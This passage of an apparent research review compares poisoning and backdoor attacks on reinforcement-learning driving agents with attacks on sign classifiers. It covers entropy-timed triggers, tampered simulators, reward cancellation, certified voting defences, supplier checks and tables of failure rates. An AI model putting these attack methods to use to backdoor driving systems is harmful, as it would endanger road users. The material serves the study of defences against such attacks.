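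Simple changes to training offer little protection for offline agents. Neither smoothing the recorded actions nor adding noise to the training updates stopped the left turn that two passing cars triggered. Voting limits the effect of poisoning without the need to search for a trigger.

Suppose a developer divides 10,000 recorded drives into 101 groups, trains a separate policy on each group and lets the policies vote on every action. Each drive belongs to one group, and the attacker can't move it to another, so one altered drive can change at most one vote. If n₁ policies vote for the winning action and n₂ for the runner-up, the result is safe from this many altered drives:

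k = (n₁ − n₂ − 1) / 2, rounded down

At a stop sign with a note on it, 80 policies might vote to brake and 21 to continue, which makes k 29. Even if the attacker had changed 29 votes, the vote without the attack would still have been at least 51 to 50 for braking. The developer therefore knows that the car would have braked without the tampering if at most 29 drives were altered.

That is only 0.29% of the recording. *BAFFLE* altered a random 10% of entries, which could affect almost every drive and leave no guarantee. Each policy also learns from only about 99 drives, so the policies together may drive worse than one policy trained on all the drives. Splitting the drives into fewer groups would give each policy more data but lower the largest possible k.

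The guarantee covers one action at one observation. To extend it to a whole trip, the developer would have to show that the vote is safe at every step or follow every route that a changed action could lead to. The guarantee also ensures only that the action is the one honest data would have produced. If the honest policies would all misread a sign with a sticker on it and drive on, a unanimous vote to continue would still have the highest possible guarantee.

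Reese and colleagues also point to randomised smoothing, which adds noise during training to make a model more robust. They argue that the field needs more defences with guarantees, because attackers can easily adapt to defences based on rules of thumb.

### Checking suppliers and adding independent information

A developer can also try to keep poisoned material out. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations check where data and models come from, filter inputs, monitor how models behave in use and have a dedicated team attack them before release. For driving data, a company can deny contractors access to its original logs and recalculate the rewards from those logs. This would expose a changed action or reward, but not a trigger that attackers staged on the road while the car was recording.

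Checking a downloaded network's design against the published one is fairly easy, so an attacker has more to gain from hiding a backdoor in the weights. If a downloaded file exactly matches the official version, nobody has changed it since publication, but the official version may itself contain a backdoor.

Simulators need a different test. Daze changes which action the simulator carries out, so a developer could check for this by running the same actions from the same starting positions in a second simulator from an unrelated supplier, with all deliberate noise switched off, and comparing the results. If Daze changes the action on 1% of steps, a 300-step test has a 95% chance of including at least one changed action. A careful attacker could delay the tampering until long training runs, so the developer would also have to compare samples from the actual training.

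If all of these checks fail, a separate source of information, such as the detailed map in Waymo's cars, can still prevent the wrong action. Suppose a map lists 99% of permanent stop signs, and a car stops whenever either the map or the camera indicates one. If a yellow note made the camera misread stop signs 90.3% of the time, the car would miss only about 0.9% of the permanent ones. However, it would sometimes stop at a junction where the city had removed the sign.

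The map provides this protection only if it acts outside the poisoned network. If it is an input to an end-to-end policy, poisoned training can teach the policy to ignore it whenever a note is present. A carmaker that updates its map with the same faulty sign classifier could copy the misreading into the map. A temporary stop sign at roadworks may not be on the map, which would leave the car dependent on its cameras.

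## How the evidence for reinforcement learning compares with supervised learning

Most attacks on reinforcement learning began as attacks on classifiers. A survey by Demontis and colleagues dates the first example of each kind, and the attack on classifiers always came first. Test-time attacks on classifiers date from 2004 and 2005, and the first on reinforcement learning agents from 2017. Poisoning meant to stop a model from learning its task appeared in 2012 for classifiers and 2017 for agents. Model stealing, in which an attacker copies a model by observing its behaviour, appeared in 2016 for classifiers and 2021 for agents. For backdoors, the survey gives 2017 for classifiers and 2020 for agents, though TrojDRL, a backdoor attack on agents, first appeared in 2019.

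The shortest gap was one year, for poisoning that affects only certain inputs. The 2018 attack targeted contextual bandits, a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which the agent receives a reward immediately after each action and the action doesn't change what the agent encounters next. This makes the agent similar to a classifier.

The delay has continued with newer attacks. Researchers planted clean-label backdoors in sign classifiers in 2019. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) present *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* as the first analysis of such backdoors in policies that copy recorded actions. These dates show when researchers studied each system, not whether agents resist attacks better.

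Demontis and colleagues describe attacks on driving agents as "largely simulator-based". Only three of the 13 papers they list involve poisoning. Their survey illustrates backdoors with a car that drives correctly until it meets a stop sign with a yellow sticker, but none of the 13 papers tested that.

The survey suggests that one reason for the lack of tests on real cars is their price, which is easily more than $20,000. Researchers tested altered signs on four production models without that expense by borrowing and renting cars. Borrowing or renting would not work for poisoning, because the experimenter would have to replace the car's driving software with a poisoned version.

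### Labels and delayed returns

Unlike a classifier trained on a wrong label, an agent that receives a false reward can also get evidence against it from the consequences of its actions. This helps defend against simple attacks. In Car Racing, for example, TrojDRL's fixed rewards did not produce a reliable backdoor without ruining the agent's normal driving.

Attackers with more access can overcome the problem by cancelling the later rewards, as in SleeperNets. In the Daze attack from *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, the delayed return even helps the attacker. Harsh penalties therefore protect an agent against fixed false rewards but not against a tampered simulator.

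Rewards may also be harder to inspect than labels. A person can see that a photograph of a stop sign is mislabeled "speed limit", but whether a reward of 0 is correct depends on the rest of the drive. This should help the attacker, although the experiments mostly measured whether the poisoned agent performed normally, not whether a person could find the altered rewards.

### A fixed dataset and data from the agent's own actions

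A poisoned image stays in the dataset, so the network trains on it in every pass through the data. An agent in a simulator produces its own data, so an attacker has to make the trigger appear often enough during training.

Reese and colleagues describe how the TrojAI teams built poisoned agents. In the world with randomly placed lava, the trigger seldom occurred by chance, so the teams created some episodes in which the agent was certain to see it. They also found that the best mixture of normal and poisoned experience depended on the environment, the trigger, the target behaviour and the training method. An attacker who couldn't practise on a similar agent would have to guess the right mixture, which helps the defender.

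The advantage passes back to an attacker who controls the simulator, because every retraining run there produces new poisoned data.

Chen and colleagues argue that poisoning has equivalent effects on offline agents and on agents that learn by acting, because both train on poisoned data. This is true only if the attacker keeps tampering with the experience of the agent that learns by acting. Suppose that agent starts with Chen and colleagues' poisoned recordings, then practises in an untampered simulator where two cars sometimes pass it together. When they do, it turns left, leaves the road and receives a penalty of 10. After enough of these failures it should learn to drive straight on, whereas an offline agent never receives this correction.

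### Single errors and sequences

A sign classifier's task ends when it gives an answer, but a driving agent keeps acting and may recover from a wrong action or make the situation worse. The driving test by Gong and colleagues showed that recovery helps the defender when the trigger appears only briefly.

The advantage passes to the attacker if the attacker can choose when the trigger appears. Kalra and colleagues chose these moments using entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

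H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

If a policy brakes with 99.9% probability, its entropy is close to 0. If it is equally likely to brake or continue, its entropy is about 0.69, the highest possible for two actions. Kalra and colleagues used entropy to find critical states, where the trigger should do the most damage. Their attack substantially reduced the performance of policies that seemed almost normal without the trigger, even when very little of the training data was poisoned.

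Those policies learned by supervised learning, without rewards. The chance to recover and the risk of a badly timed error therefore come from acting repeatedly. A car that learned by copying human drivers has both, just as one trained with rewards does.

### The same poisoned drives, three learning methods

The closest controlled comparison comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained three kinds of driver on data with the same 10% poisoning rate. The trigger was two cars passing together, and the target action was a sudden left turn. One driver used behaviour cloning, and the others used BCQ and COptiDICE, two offline reinforcement learning methods. These are the shares of trips that failed:

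| Task and method | Clean training | Poisoned, no trigger | Poisoned, with trigger | Increase with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, behaviour cloning | 21% | 33% | 90% | 57 points |
| Easy, BCQ | 0% | 0% | 69% | 69 points |
| Easy, COptiDICE | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| Medium, behaviour cloning | 42% | 45% | 71% | 26 points |
| Medium, BCQ | 22% | 28% | 83% | 55 points |
| Medium, COptiDICE | 23% | 15% | 100% | 85 points |
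| Hard, behaviour cloning | 25% | 35% | 31% | −4 points |
| Hard, BCQ | 0% | 37% | 78% | 41 points |
| Hard, COptiDICE | 18% | 33% | 100% | 67 points |

COptiDICE was the most vulnerable method on every task, since it never completed a trip with the trigger present. On the easy task, the order of the other two depends on the measure. The trigger cut the cloned driver's completed trips from 67% to 10% and BCQ's from 100% to 31%. The cloned driver lost fewer percentage points than BCQ (57 against 69) but a larger share of its successful trips (85% against 69%). On the medium and hard tasks, the trigger affected the cloned driver less than BCQ on both measures.

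With 100 trips in each condition, chance alone could easily produce the four-point improvement on the hard task, so it doesn't mean that the trigger helped. The cloned driver's average reward still fell by 12% when the trigger appeared, compared with 81% for COptiDICE.

The cloned driver failed between 21% and 42% of its trips even with clean training, which left less room for it to get worse, so we can't conclude that behaviour cloning is safer. For example, in simulated rain on the medium task, the trigger raised the cloned driver's failure rate from 73% to 78% and COptiDICE's from 45% to 100%.

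Poisoning also cut the cloned driver's reward on the easy task without the trigger from 210.5 to 95.3, whereas BCQ's reward hardly changed. That drop would probably have led a developer to reject the cloned driver before it reached a road.

Chen and colleagues suggest that behaviour cloning may simply produce fragile drivers, or may resist this kind of tampering. A second experiment is evidence against general resistance. They trained another cloned driver only on drives with a low safety cost, and its failure rate on the hard task rose from 36% to 71% when the trigger appeared. The poisoned drives were short and had low safety costs, so they passed the filter.

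The filter may even have strengthened the attack. If it removed half of the clean drives and none of the poisoned ones, the share of poisoned drives would have risen from 10% to about 18%. Chen and colleagues don't report how many drives the filter removed, so this explanation is a guess.

The altered rewards may explain some of the gap between the methods. Behaviour cloning ignores them, while COptiDICE gives more weight to recorded actions that lead to high rewards at an acceptable cost. Repeating the experiment with the poisoned actions but the original rewards would show how much of the gap the altered rewards explain.

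### Other matched comparisons

Gong and colleagues trained nine algorithms on the same poisoned datasets, but only three drove well without the trigger, so the results don't give a clear ranking either.

The same study compared two attacks, one that replaces honest entries with poisoned ones and one that adds poisoned entries to the dataset. The agents' performance differed by only 0.9% on average across four tasks and four poisoning rates. However, adding entries changes the size of the dataset, which makes the tampering easier to detect.

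In the painted-line experiments in the CARLA simulator, the driver trained with rewards was weaker to begin with, the opposite of the problem in Chen and colleagues' comparison. Neither study therefore isolates the effect of using rewards.

The TrojAI programme tested backdoor detectors on both classifiers and agents, which allows a comparison of defences. Detectors that met its threshold scored slightly higher on agents than on street-sign classifiers, but the agents were much smaller. Dividing the size of each dataset by the number of models gives about 145 MB for a sign classifier, compared with 69, 33 and 1 MB for agents in the three worlds. Weight analysis works best on small networks, so the higher scores may be due mostly to network size rather than reinforcement learning.

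The programme also built more image classifiers than agents, roughly 6,800 compared with 1,900. It held separate rounds for removing backdoors from image classifiers and from language models, but none for agents.

### Comparing the results

The table covers both poisoning and test-time attacks, because the only tests on production cars used altered signs:

| | Supervised sign recognition | Reinforcement learning agents |
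|---|---|---|
| Poisoning rate | About 0.1% of images for a simple patch on a classifier; over half for some detectors | 0.025% of states for TrojDRL; 1% of steps for Daze; 10% of recorded drives for Chen and colleagues |
| Access needed | Training images and usually labels; only the sign for a sticker | Rewards and observations, the simulator, or recorded drives; software inside the car for many test-time attacks |
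| Physical tests | Real signs with stickers, notes or other triggers | Small indoor robots with printed or foam triggers |
| Tests on production cars | Altered signs only, with 2 of 30 combinations successful in the largest test | None found |
| Defences | Repair reduced attack success to 7% on image classifiers, with known examples of triggers | Good detection on small agents; some repairs in games; none tested on a real vehicle |

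TrojDRL has the lowest percentage in the table, but its 0.025% was 20,000 states, while the 0.1% for a sign classifier was only about 39 images. The attack on the agent therefore needed about 500 times as many alterations. This may not matter to an attacker who runs the simulator, since software can make the changes automatically, but it would matter to someone who has to edit files by hand.

A poisoned drive is also a larger unit than a poisoned step, since a drive contains many steps. A sign dataset has no equivalent to a drive because each image is a separate example.

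The success rates are just as hard to compare. The classifier in BadNets misread 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square, which doesn't establish how often a car would crash. The cloned driver failed 90% of its trips on the easy task, but some of those trips would have failed without the trigger.

Clean performance can differ in the same way. In the stop-sign example, suppose half the signs are stop signs and the agent runs one stop sign in every 100. Its average reward per sign falls from −0.5 to −0.54, which is 8% worse. A classifier that misread the same signs would lose only half a percentage point of accuracy. A 1% fall in return and a one-point fall in accuracy are therefore not equal evidence that an attack is stealthy.

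In the production-car tests, the researchers changed only the signs, and the cars had no known backdoors, so the results could make the evidence on road-sign poisoning look much closer to ordinary driving than it is. No test in either column put a deliberately poisoned model in control of a production car. For poisoning alone, the supervised evidence is closer to ordinary driving than the reinforcement learning evidence, mainly because researchers photographed real signs with triggers on them.

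Research on defences is also uneven. Demontis and colleagues found that the defences for agents all adapt techniques first developed for classifiers. Of the 37 entries in their list, six deal with poisoning, and only one of those deals with a backdoor. The list omits several backdoor defences, including BIRD and the safe-subspace method, so it understates the work on backdoors. They found only two defences tested on a driving task, both in simulation. One test used a straight road and the other a junction with several agents.
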